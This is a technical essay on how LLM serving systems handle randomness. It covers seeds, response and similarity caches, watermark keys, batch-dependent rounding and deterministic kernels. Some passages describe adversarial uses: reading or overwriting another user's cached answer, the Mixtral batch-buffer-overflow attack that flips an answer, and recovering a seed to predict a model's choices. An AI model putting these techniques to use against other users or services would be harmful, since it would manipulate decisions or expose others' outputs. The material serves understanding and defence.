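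As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists a temperature range of 0 to 2, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Settings above 1 make choices more random than the model's own scores would. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a range of 0 to 1 for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, with a default of 1, so customers there can lower the randomness from the default but can't raise it.

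Losing these controls is probably an improvement for a model that ought to randomise. Customers can no longer change its odds by accident, and a developer who knows the one temperature in use can train the model to produce the right odds at that temperature. But customers can't correct the odds if the developer gets them wrong. Google recommends that customers who want more predictable answers put explicit rules in the system instruction, the operator's standing text at the start of a conversation. Unlike a temperature setting, these rules are visible to the model and change its scores.

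OpenAI is phasing out its seed setting too. The company introduced it for two models on 6 November 2023, according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Each response came with a fingerprint, a code identifying the configuration of OpenAI's servers, so that customers could tell when a change there might alter their results. OpenAI now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. It recommends a different interface, Responses, for new projects, but a customer who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum had found no way to set a seed there. Anthropic's list of sampling settings for its newest models contains no seed. Google Cloud still documents a seed setting and uses a random value if the customer doesn't supply one. Google's July announcement withdrew temperature and the cut-offs but did not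 mention the seed, so customers may still be able to fix the random draw on models whose temperature they can't set.

OpenAI and Google Cloud promise only a "best effort" to return the same answer for the same seed. A temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer either. Google Cloud describes results at that setting as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible because of how servers process requests together.

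A best-effort seed doesn't guarantee that two copies of a model will share a draw, or that a driver who needs separate draws will get them. The reuse rate lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and it can change whenever the provider changes its servers. It is probably highest for short answers. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses generally become less deterministic as the permitted length grows, even with a seed. A small difference can redirect the text at many points in a long reply, but at only one point in a one-word decision.

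## Stored responses and watermark keys

A program can leave the temperature at 1, set no seed and still get the same answer every time it sends the same prompt. The cause may be a response cache, which stores an answer and returns it when the same request comes in again, or a watermark, which replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key. Companies use caches to save money and watermarks to recognise text their models wrote, and they may not notice that either one also keeps repeated decisions from being independent.

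### Exact-match caches

OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes a cache that works with every model the company offers. For each request, OpenRouter computes a lookup key from the customer's API key (the credential sent with each request), the model, the type of interface, whether the answer arrives in pieces, and a hash of the request's contents. If OpenRouter has already stored an answer under that lookup key (a hit), the customer gets it word for word at no charge. Otherwise (a miss), OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider and stores the reply. Answers expire after five minutes by default, and customers can choose any lifetime from one second to 24 hours.

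The temperature is part of the request, so changing it from 1 to 0.9 produces a new lookup key. If the key matches a stored response, the temperature has no further effect, because no sampler runs. A request that leaves out the temperature and one that sets it to the default value have different keys, even if the model would process them identically.

AI Gateway, a service from the network company Cloudflare that sits between an operator's program and the model providers, has a similar cache. According to Cloudflare's *Caching*, stored answers can last from one minute to a month. Operators can also replace the computed key with their own label, and all requests with that label then share one stored answer.

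Both companies leave caching off by default, but the person who turns it on may not be the person who writes the prompts. On OpenRouter, a customer can enable it in a preset (a saved group of settings), and it then applies to every request that uses the preset. Both services mark each response as a cache hit or miss, so a programmer who knows where to look can tell whether a response came from the cache.

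If two identical requests reach OpenRouter at the same moment, both miss the cache, because neither answer is ready to reuse. The two copies that had to choose the same side would therefore get separate draws if they sent their requests at the same time, but would share a draw if one waited until the other had its answer.

### Similarity caches

People rarely phrase a question exactly the same way twice. *SemanticALLI* (2026) tested a cache on 500 prompts and found no exact matches, but accepting similar prompts produced 194 hits.

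The usual method turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models*, Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues (2025) give the standard rule, under which the system returns the answer to the most similar stored prompt if its similarity to the new prompt exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system reuse stored answers more often.

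Cloudflare's AI Search, which answers questions about an operator's documents, compares wording instead. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* explains that the service splits a prompt into short overlapping runs of words, computes a compact fingerprint from them and looks for a stored prompt with a similar fingerprint. At the default setting, "What's the weather like today?" matches "How's the weather today?", and at the loosest setting it also matches "Give me the forecast". Stored answers last 48 hours by default, but before June 2026 they lasted 30 days, according to Cloudflare's *Control AI Search similarity cache freshness* (2026).

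Adding a request number to the prompt forces a new draw when the cache requires an exact match, but it may not when the cache accepts similar prompts. If the 99 two-word runs in a 100-word prompt are all different, changing one word in the middle alters only two of them, so the old and new prompts still share 97 of the 101 runs that appear in either. Microsoft's similarity cache can also ignore the system message when it compares prompts, a setting Microsoft recommends. A request number in the system message would then make no difference. Bypassing the cache is safer for any decision that needs its own draw.

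Similarity caches can also return an answer to a different question. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, tested one with a loose threshold on two collections of real questions. The cache returned a stored answer for between 51% and 60% of the questions. In a sample of those cases, a language model judged only 2.1% to 3.9% of the stored answers acceptable for the new question. With the same threshold but a different embedding model, the cache returned a stored answer for every question.

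A stricter threshold reduces these errors but cannot reliably remove them. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that adding a condition to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the question's embedding. Microsoft warns customers that stored answers may be incorrect, outdated or unsafe for the new request.

A similarity cache would be a serious problem for the model that chose restaurants to inspect. Its 100 prompts differ only in a name and a few facts, so the cache might return the first restaurant's answer for all the others. Under a shared seed, the model at least chose the riskier restaurants first, but a stored "no" would exempt a restaurant regardless of its risk.

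### Prefix caching

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer "prompt caching" (also called prefix caching), which saves a model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt rather than its answers. The model computes these results, known as keys and values, for each token and uses them to process later tokens. When another request begins with the same text, the server loads the saved results and computes only the rest.

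With prefix caching, the sampler still makes a new draw for every token of the answer. OpenAI says that the model generates a new response each time and that identical requests may produce different outputs. Anthropic says that prompt caching doesn't affect how the model generates its output. The absent-minded driver's two draws therefore remain separate.

Reusing a prefix can still change the scores slightly through rounding, the subject of the next section. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran a model with greedy decoding on llama.cpp, an open-source serving program, with and without prefix reuse. At 16-bit precision, 37.4% of multi-step tasks came out differently. These differences don't make two calls share a random number.

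### The hit rate as a reuse rate

Suppose the driver's program uses an exact-match cache with a five-minute lifetime, and nobody else sends the same prompt. If he reaches the second exit within five minutes of the first, he gets the stored "continue" and ends up at the motel. If he takes longer, the model makes a new draw. The reuse rate is therefore the hit rate on his second calls. If half of those calls are hits, he does no better than by always continuing. With a 24-hour lifetime, nearly all of them would be hits.

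The overall hit rate that an operator sees can be much lower than the share of repeated decisions that reuse a draw. For example, a program might make 1,000 calls, of which 900 have prompts that never recur and 100 form 50 pairs of repeated decisions, each pair with its own prompt. If the second call in every pair is a hit, every repeated decision reuses its draw, but the overall hit rate is only 5%.

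Helicone's *Intelligent LLM response caching to reduce costs and improve latency* describes a compromise in which the company's gateway can store several answers to the same request. Helicone recommends this for creative applications. If a gateway picks at random from ten stored answers, two calls get the same one a tenth of the time, and the driver's expected payoff is 1.267. But the ten answers may happen to be eight "continues" and two "exits", and the odds of continuing then stay at 4 to 1 until the answers expire.

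### Learning someone else's answer in advance

A cache can also reveal a choice to an opponent. Suppose an application asks a model to choose "left" two times in three and "right" otherwise, and a guard tries to guess the choice. If the guard uses the application first and gets "right", the next person to trigger the same request before the cached answer expires will also get "right". The guard doesn't need to know the seed, the model's scores or the prompt. A guard who asks second can find out what the previous person was told.

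This works only if both people use the same cache. OpenRouter keeps a separate cache for each API key, and Cloudflare includes the provider credential in its lookup key, so different customers normally don't see each other's answers. But an operator often sends all its users' requests with one credential, and those users share stored answers unless something in the request identifies them. Microsoft lets operators divide the cache by user or group, and Helicone offers a similar option. Iyengar and colleagues' system includes caches that many clients share on purpose, to get more hits.

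Some requesters can replace a stored answer as well as read it. OpenRouter accepts an instruction to delete the stored answer and store a new one. A guard who could send that instruction through the application would need three attempts on average to store "right" as the answer for the next person.

### A cache that can keep draws separate

LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, stores one answer per prompt. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes Mnimi, which instead stores a growing list of separately drawn answers for each prompt. The programmer controls how the program reads the list by choosing one of two code wrappers.

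The Repeatable wrapper starts at the top of the list on every call. The Independent wrapper continues from where the last call stopped, so each call gets answers that no earlier call has used. If the list runs out, Mnimi gets more answers from the model. One example uses a prompt for a number between 1 and 1000. Under Repeatable, one call returns 131, and a later call for two numbers returns 131 and 561. Under Independent, a call for two numbers returns 131 and 561, and the next returns 452 and 980.

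Programmers can also put one wrapper inside another. Dai and colleagues show how to give a player the same number throughout one game and a new number in the next. Cristau and colleagues' game of repeated rounds required this arrangement.

The Independent wrapper ensures that two calls in the same run never receive the same stored answer, but the answers are independent only if the provider drew them independently. Mnimi can't correct for a provider that uses a fixed seed. If the program saves its list to disk, the next run replays the same answers in the same order. This helps a researcher looking for a bug, but a deployed agent would repeat the previous run's choices, and anyone who could read the file would know them in advance.

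Dai and colleagues tried Mnimi on SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous descriptions of programming problems. SpecFix scores a description by generating programs and tests from it. This scoring step uses Repeatable so that the same description always gets the same score. The rewriting step uses Independent because otherwise SpecFix would get the same failed rewrite on every attempt.

The tool's first run, on 100 problems with GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 1, cost $1.10. A second run reproduced it exactly for free. Doubling the number of programs per description cost $0.84 with the stored answers and $1.68 without them. Doubling the number of tests cost $0.11 with them and $1.36 without. The evaluation covers cost, time and repeatability, while the independence of the answers follows from how the wrapper reads the list.

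### How a watermark key determines the draw

A watermark lets a provider recognise its model's text. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a version that doesn't change the model's probabilities. It replaces the sampler's random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function of a secret key and the preceding tokens, as *Permute-and-Flip* (2024) explains. The same input always gives the same numbers, but they look random to anyone without the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues published a scheme in 2023 that instead replaces the random numbers used in inverse transform sampling.

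Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, set out Aaronson's rule. Let $K$ be the key and $w$ the window, meaning the last few tokens. The function gives each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 that depends on $v$, $w$ and $K$. If the model gives the token probability $p_v$, the sampler selects

$$\arg\max_v \, R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

This is another form of the Gumbel-max method, and it makes the same choice from the same numbers. In the earlier example, "left" (probability 2/3) receives 0.30 and "right" (probability 1/3) receives 0.80. The results are $0.30^{1.5} = 0.164$ and $0.80^3 = 0.512$, so the method again chooses "right".

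Averaged over many keys, the rule selects each token with probability $p_v$, as ordinary Gumbel-max sampling does. A provider that keeps one key doesn't get that average on repeated calls. With the same key, window and probabilities, the example gives "right" every time, though another key might always give "left". A watermarked model can therefore return the same response to everyone who sends the same prompt, even if the watermark leaves the distribution of a single response, averaged over keys, unchanged. *GumbelSoft* (2024) noted that users might get frustrated when a model keeps recommending the same thing.

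### Repeated answers under a fixed key

In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with vLLM's built-in Gumbel watermark. When an operator turns it on, it applies to every request that doesn't opt out. The researchers requested ten short answers to each of 600 trivia questions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 1. All ten answers were identical for 36% of the questions without the watermark and 99.9% with it.

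Many applications treat agreement among several answers as a sign that the model is probably right. With the watermark, the level of agreement predicted correctness no better than chance.

Adding a random number to each prompt helped only a little. All ten answers were still identical for 81% of the questions, because vLLM's window covers only four tokens. If every response contains the same phrase just before the decision, such as "The answer is", that phrase can fill the window, and the watermark then supplies the same random numbers whatever came earlier. A fixed answer format can therefore link the final decisions even when the reasoning differs. With a shared seed, different reasoning usually moves those decisions to different positions, where they get different random numbers.

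Using more keys reduces the problem. TextSeal has two and picks one at random for each token. If it picks the second key with probability $\alpha$, two calls use the same key with probability $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, which is at least 1/2. The table applies this to the driver, keeping his continuation probability at 2/3 and averaging payoffs over the possible keys.

| Keys | Reuse rate | Driver's expected payoff |
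|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 0.667 |
| Two keys, the second used 10% of the time (vLLM's default for this method) | 0.82 | 0.787 |
| Two keys, used equally | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Ten keys, chosen at random | 0.10 | 1.267 |
| A different key for each call | 0 | 1.333 |

More keys make the watermark harder to detect, because the provider has to test a text against all of them and demand stronger evidence to avoid false alarms.

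Guo and colleagues' own method, SOLO, uses one key and records every window that the responses to a request have used. The first response to reach a window gets numbers from the key, and any later response that reaches it gets ordinary random numbers. This makes the responses to one request exactly independent. SOLO also adds tokens from further back to each window, so that fewer windows repeat and more of the text carries the watermark. But the driver makes two separate requests, and SOLO starts a new record for each, so both would get the same numbers.

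### What the key reveals

To detect the watermark, the key holder recomputes the number $R$ for each token in a text and adds up $-\ln(1-R)$. Ordinary text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the sampler tends to pick tokens with high $R$. The token "right" in the example had $R = 0.80$, so it contributes 1.61. The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model.

Predicting a choice normally requires both the key and the model's probabilities, but a key holder with only a rough idea of the model's preferences could often predict the answer. For example, if the key produces 0.30 for "left" and 0.80 for "right", the model answers "right" unless it gives "left" a probability above 84%.

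Nobody can feasibly compute the watermark's pseudorandom numbers without the key. To an outsider, though, the watermark acts like a server that restarts from the same secret seed on every call. The same prompt gets the same answer each time, so an outsider who has seen the first answer can predict the later ones without the key.

### SynthID-Text

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, uses ordinary randomness for part of the choice. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to score every candidate. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random.

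In a tournament with one match between two candidates, each "right" with probability 1/3 and otherwise "left", the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. If "right" scores 1 and "left" scores 0, "right" wins whenever at least one candidate is "right", which has probability 5/9. If the scores are reversed, "right" wins only when both candidates are "right", which has probability 1/9. If the scores are equal, the probability stays at 1/3. The average over the four equally likely pairs of scores is also 1/3. A single round therefore changes the odds for a given key without fixing the answer, although each further round reduces the remaining randomness. Sander and colleagues say the tournament avoids the complete determinism of the Gumbel watermark.

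Under a Gumbel watermark, a window that recurs within a response brings back the same random numbers and can trap the model in a loop. To address this, SynthID-Text uses the key only the first time a window appears in a response and samples normally after that. Its designers also defined a version that keeps track of windows across several responses. According to Guo and colleagues, the system was configured to cover only one response because the wider version makes the watermark harder to detect. Two calls with the same prompt therefore still begin with the same scores from the key.

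Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, as Sander and colleagues reported in May 2026. In November, Guo and colleagues still described it as running in a production assistant. If a user asks Gemini to choose at random in two new conversations, the choices may therefore not be independent.

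## Batch-dependent rounding

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should always get the same answer, but on a busy server it sometimes doesn't. The server rounds its sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing at once, which slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens from call to call. Caches and watermark keys can have the opposite effect, making repeated answers agree when an operator expects them to differ.

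This leftover variation is a poor source of randomness for an operator because of how it arises.

### From the order of addition to a different answer

A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, loses the other two fours in the same way, and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8, and it rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Many language models run with similar precision, in bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight binary digits, or a little over two decimal ones.

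Graphics processors do these sums with small programs called kernels, and the order of addition can depend on the size of the batch. *CoRun* gives an example with four numbers per request and two processing units. When a request is alone, the kernel splits its four numbers between the two units so that neither is idle, which produces the pairwise order. A batch of four requests has enough work to give each unit whole requests, so the kernel adds each request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the request's sum would be 1010 when it is alone and 1000 in a batch of four.

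Batch size depends on how busy the server is. Serving programs add new requests and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch can change size many times during a single answer. The requester can't see or control the batch size.

A different last digit matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If rounding moves each score by at most $\varepsilon$, the leading token can be overtaken only if it leads by at most $2\varepsilon$. When that happens, greedy decoding picks the other token, and every later step starts from a different text. *LLM-42* ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, first one at a time and then under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, and most pairs then differed again almost immediately.

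In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) checked whether small errors build up before a token changes. They compared the model's saved keys and values in a batch with those from a reference run. The discrepancy stayed flat until the first token that differed, then jumped at least twelvefold.

### Why concurrent threads are rarely the cause

Differences between runs are often attributed to concurrency. A graphics processor runs thousands of threads at once. If each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which thread finished first. This operation, called an atomic add, does make results vary from run to run.

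Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay by Horace He published in September 2025, argues that the variation comes from other people's requests, which change the batches, and not from atomic adds. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same bits every time. Computing a language model's scores normally involves no atomic adds, because kernels can run fast without them. A large batch has enough rows to keep every processing unit busy, and with a small batch the kernel can split a sum and combine the parts in a fixed order. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same answers.

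Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on a range of models and NVIDIA processors. Results were identical to the last bit whenever the hardware, software, number format, batch size and division of work between processors stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their kernels did use atomic adds, so the usual explanation is right in these few cases.

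*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the errors as a small set of arithmetic paths, because batches of the same shape always follow the same path. The set can be very small. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the server was processing a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens.

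### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. The 1,000-token answers came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

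Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits. For this split it is

$$H = -0.992 \log_2 0.992 - 0.008 \log_2 0.008 \approx 0.07.$$

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, about as much as 15 such splits combined. Someone who always guessed "Queens" would be right 99.2% of the time.

The complete texts varied more, because they diverged again later. There were 80 versions, none making up more than 7.8% of the answers, so their entropy was between 3.7 and 6.3 bits, or a few coin tosses per 1,000 tokens. An operator could in principle collect this randomness by hashing each whole answer into a number, but the amount depends on the server's traffic that day and can fall to zero without warning. When the company changed the kernels so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

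### How often a token flips

Chu and colleagues measured how often batching changes a token in five open models. They counted only positions up to the first difference in each answer, because after that the model is continuing a different text. The table shows the share of those positions where the token changed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
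|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 1.16% | 0.67% | 0.47% | 0.36% | 0.48% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.02% | 0.86% | 0.61% | 0.45% | 0.32% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 1.09% | 1.27% | 0.84% | 0.59% | 0.51% |

If every position were equally likely to flip, the first flip would come after 80 to 310 tokens on average, which fits the long matching openings in *LLM-42*.

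Most flips replace one high-scoring token with another. In four of the five models, the alternative was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason at length, the alternative was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips. Near-ties are uncommon. On the competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's top token scored less than 0.5 above the runner-up at only 4% of steps, and less than 1 above it at 7%.

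When a model reasons before it answers, rounding changes the final answer much less often than the wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K at three levels of load with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B, the load changed the text of 790 responses but the final answer in only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text of 484 and the final answer in 16.

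### Rounding as a substitute for a draw

Suppose an operator sets the temperature to zero and relies on rounding to vary the absent-minded driver's choices. The model gives odds of 2 to 1 for "continue", a log-odds lead of 0.693. Rounding usually can't reverse a lead that large, so the driver continues at both intersections and ends up at the motel. Even if "exit" came up 0.8% of the time, as the rarer Feynman wording did, and independently at each intersection, his expected payoff would be only 1.016, compared with 1.333 if each choice were drawn independently at the model's odds.

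The odds of each wording would also have little to do with the model's probabilities. "Queens" and "New York City" presumably had almost equal scores, since rounding could swap them, yet one appeared 124 times as often as the other. The split depends on how often the server used batch sizes that produced each wording.

A one-word decision after a long prompt may not vary, because the server computes the first token of the answer while it processes the prompt. At that stage, Cankaya found no effect of batch size above about 4,000 tokens.

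Batch-dependent rounding doesn't guarantee that calls are independent either. Calls get different rounding only if the traffic changes between them, which may not happen. On a quiet server, both of the driver's calls run alone, so they get the same rounding and the same result. If a program sends two copies of a prompt at once and they land in the same batch, their results will normally match too, because most kernels treat every position in a batch alike.

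The variation isn't reliably secret either. Anyone who can send requests can change the batch size. On a busy public service an opponent would have little control over the exact number, but on a private server with no other traffic they might control it completely. They could then test in advance which batch sizes make the model answer "exit". Cankaya's results imply that someone who knows the hardware, software and model needs only the batch size at each step to recompute the scores exactly. (If the server processes prompts and answers together, they also need the lengths of the requests.)

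Rounding does little harm to a proper draw. Chu and colleagues measured the largest change among the top 50 scores in Llama-3.1-8B and found a median of 0.33. If the gap between the driver's two scores grew by that much at a temperature of 1, his chance of continuing would rise from 0.667 to 0.736, and his expected payoff would fall only from 1.333 to 1.319.

### When the content of other requests matters

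With ordinary kernels, only the shape of the batch affects rounding, not the text of the other requests. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) confirmed this on graphics processors in 1,080 comparisons that changed the other inputs but kept the batch's shape.

Some ways of saving memory and time break this rule. Quantization rounds a network's internal values to a coarse grid, and some systems set the grid's spacing from the largest value in the batch. An unusual input can then change the rounding for the other inputs. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, changing only the other inputs altered 2.1% of the labels that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned in batches of 8, and 3.6% in batches of 256. Another model, BERT, was almost unaffected.

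Expert routing can have a larger effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can process from one batch. If tokens from other people's requests have filled an expert, a token that would normally go there skips it or goes to another.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, turned this into an attack on Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B. They gave it the prompt "1+1=" in a batch with seven other prompts that they controlled. They changed words in those seven at random and kept the changes that helped, until they filled one expert's quota and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

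The attack required a lot of control. It worked only when the target came last in the batch and each expert could take no more than 40% of the batch's tokens. Mixtral normally has no such limit, so it is not vulnerable. Shuffling the batch also stopped the attack. But where the attack works, an opponent can push a particular decision in a chosen direction, which is much harder to do through rounding.

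Even without a limit, load can affect routing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that tiny numerical differences can change which experts a model uses.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes the rounding error repeatable but not smaller. In the four-number example, it could always add in pairs, and the request would get 1010 instead of the exact 1012, whether or not it was alone in the batch.

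Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations that needed new kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest. A kernel often has to divide a long text into pieces to keep the processor busy, and the number of pieces usually depends on the load. The company fixed the size of each piece instead. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

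Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, rounding can still depend on the batch when the server uses the batch to choose between kernels. Xin and colleagues found that two batch-invariant kernels can round the same sum differently. Their system, Detent, fixes the few settings through which the batch influences the choice of kernel and leaves the fast kernels in place.

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature, tested on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and others. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar mode that operators turn on with a flag when they start the server. Both modes work at temperatures above zero, with a seed to make the draws repeatable. However, Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's mode changed in all 20 of their tests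 in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built batch invariance into its own software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the invariance covers both training and serving, with little loss of speed.

### What determinism costs

Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower because the kernel can't adapt to the batch. *LLM-42* tested SGLang with eleven requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all eleven, and throughput was 56% lower than without deterministic mode.

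Several teams have therefore looked for methods that need less computation. *CoRun* processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size, so the standard kernels always add in the same order. *LLM-42* generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in batches of fixed shape and goes back if any token differs. Chu and colleagues recompute a token only when the two highest scores are close, which happened in 19% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B.

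The table compares the extra time each method took. The early figure for SGLang comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published the same month as the Thinking Machines Lab essay. The tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Extra time compared with normal serving |
|---|---|
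| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, 2025 | 62% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% on average |
| vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, as measured by Xin and colleagues in 2026 | 67% to 930% |
| *CoRun*, for one step of a batch of 32 | 68% (batch-invariant kernels: 356%) |
| *LLM-42*, as measured by Chu and colleagues | 65% |
| MarginGate | 29% |
| Detent | 4% to 17% |

The built-in modes slowed down most on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. If Detent's results hold elsewhere, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid determinism. But Detent's settings need tuning for each kind of traffic, and in the worst case the wrong settings made the server four times slower.

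### Why engineers want it

The strongest demand for consistent rounding comes from reinforcement learning. A developer has a model produce answers, scores them and adjusts the network to make the good ones more likely. The adjustment relies on the probability the model gave each token when the sampler drew it, but the serving and training programs often round differently and so compute different values for that probability. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments with ordinary software, the two values matched exactly for no more than 48% of tokens at any step.

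The mismatch can ruin a training run. Xin and colleagues saw the average reward of a small reasoning model, known to be fragile, fall from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps. With identical rounding on both sides, the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse in its own experiment and found that a standard statistical correction for the mismatch could also prevent it.

Determinism also helps with debugging, since a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes is hard to find if nobody can reproduce it. It lets engineers check that the answers stay exactly the same after they change a serving program.

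The case for batch-invariant kernels is less clear for audits. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers inspectors who check whether a country is honouring an agreement to limit AI development. They need to recompute a sample of outputs, which batch-invariant kernels would make easier. But if the operator records the batch size at each step, inspectors can also check outputs exactly with ordinary kernels, and can use the rounding errors to detect unreported requests in a batch. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence, so an inspector might prefer to forbid them.

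### The case against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) reject determinism as a general goal. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what the model can do and how it can fail.

One of their experiments tested 17 models on four language-understanding tasks. They compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote among ten answers drawn at a temperature of 0.7, and measured how much accuracy each method kept when they reworded the questions. For Claude, the greedy answers kept 79% to 82% of their original accuracy and the votes kept 85% to 91%. Voting also kept more accuracy than greedy answers for most of the other models.

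This is evidence against relying on one greedy answer, and some of the gain may come just from having ten votes. It is little evidence about batch invariance, because the comparison didn't vary the kernels. An operator with batch-invariant kernels can still sample ten answers with different seeds and take a vote.

The same is true of their safety argument, which is otherwise sound. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a single greedy run will probably miss it, while 300 separate draws have a 95% chance of finding it. They add that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer once will do so every time. That is a good reason not to deploy a model with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, but rounding would offer little protection because it changes so few decisions.

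Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression tests and exact reinforcement learning. They also separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and recommend that operators aim for a stable distribution of answers instead of identical text. For the driver, that means the odds should stay at 2 to 1 however busy the server is. Batch-invariant kernels help achieve this by keeping other people's traffic from changing the model's scores.

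*LLM-42* makes the more practical objection that a server should not slow down every request for the few users who need repeatable answers. This is an argument for making determinism optional for each request.

For repeated decisions, the main danger is the default seed. When an operator turns on deterministic inference in SGLang, it uses the seed 42 for any request without its own, so the driver's two calls would share a draw unless the program sent a different seed with each.

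## Replaying a model with its seed

Someone who holds the seed and can run the same model on the same input can usually compute the model's one-word choice in advance. Long answers are much harder to forecast, because after a single wrong token the rest of the forecast diverges from the model's actual answer.

An opponent may be able to work out the seed from text the model has already written. Researchers have done this with open models in under a minute.

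### What a replay needs

A replay repeats the whole computation, so it needs everything that affected the original.

It needs the model's weights, or access to a service that runs them. But the seed is worth something even without a copy of the model. With the sampler that vLLM uses, each token draws a waiting time $x$, and Liu and Han give the chance that a token with probability $p$ wins once someone knows that time:

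$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}.$$

A token with probability 1/3 and a waiting time of 0.05 is chosen 90% of the time. An opponent who knows the seed and has a rough idea of the model's probabilities can therefore sometimes predict a choice without running the model.

The replay also needs the full input, including the parts users don't see, such as the operator's hidden instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference copy than the other two. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their divergence. To predict an agent that looks up live prices before acting, a forecaster would have to know those prices beforehand.

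The sampler's method and settings matter too. Speculative decoding complicates replay. In one well-known version, the server may accept a token that a small model proposed, reject it and draw a replacement, or draw an extra token after accepting every proposal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record which of these happened for each token, so that someone can replay the sampling later. A forecaster has no such record and would have to run the small model as well.

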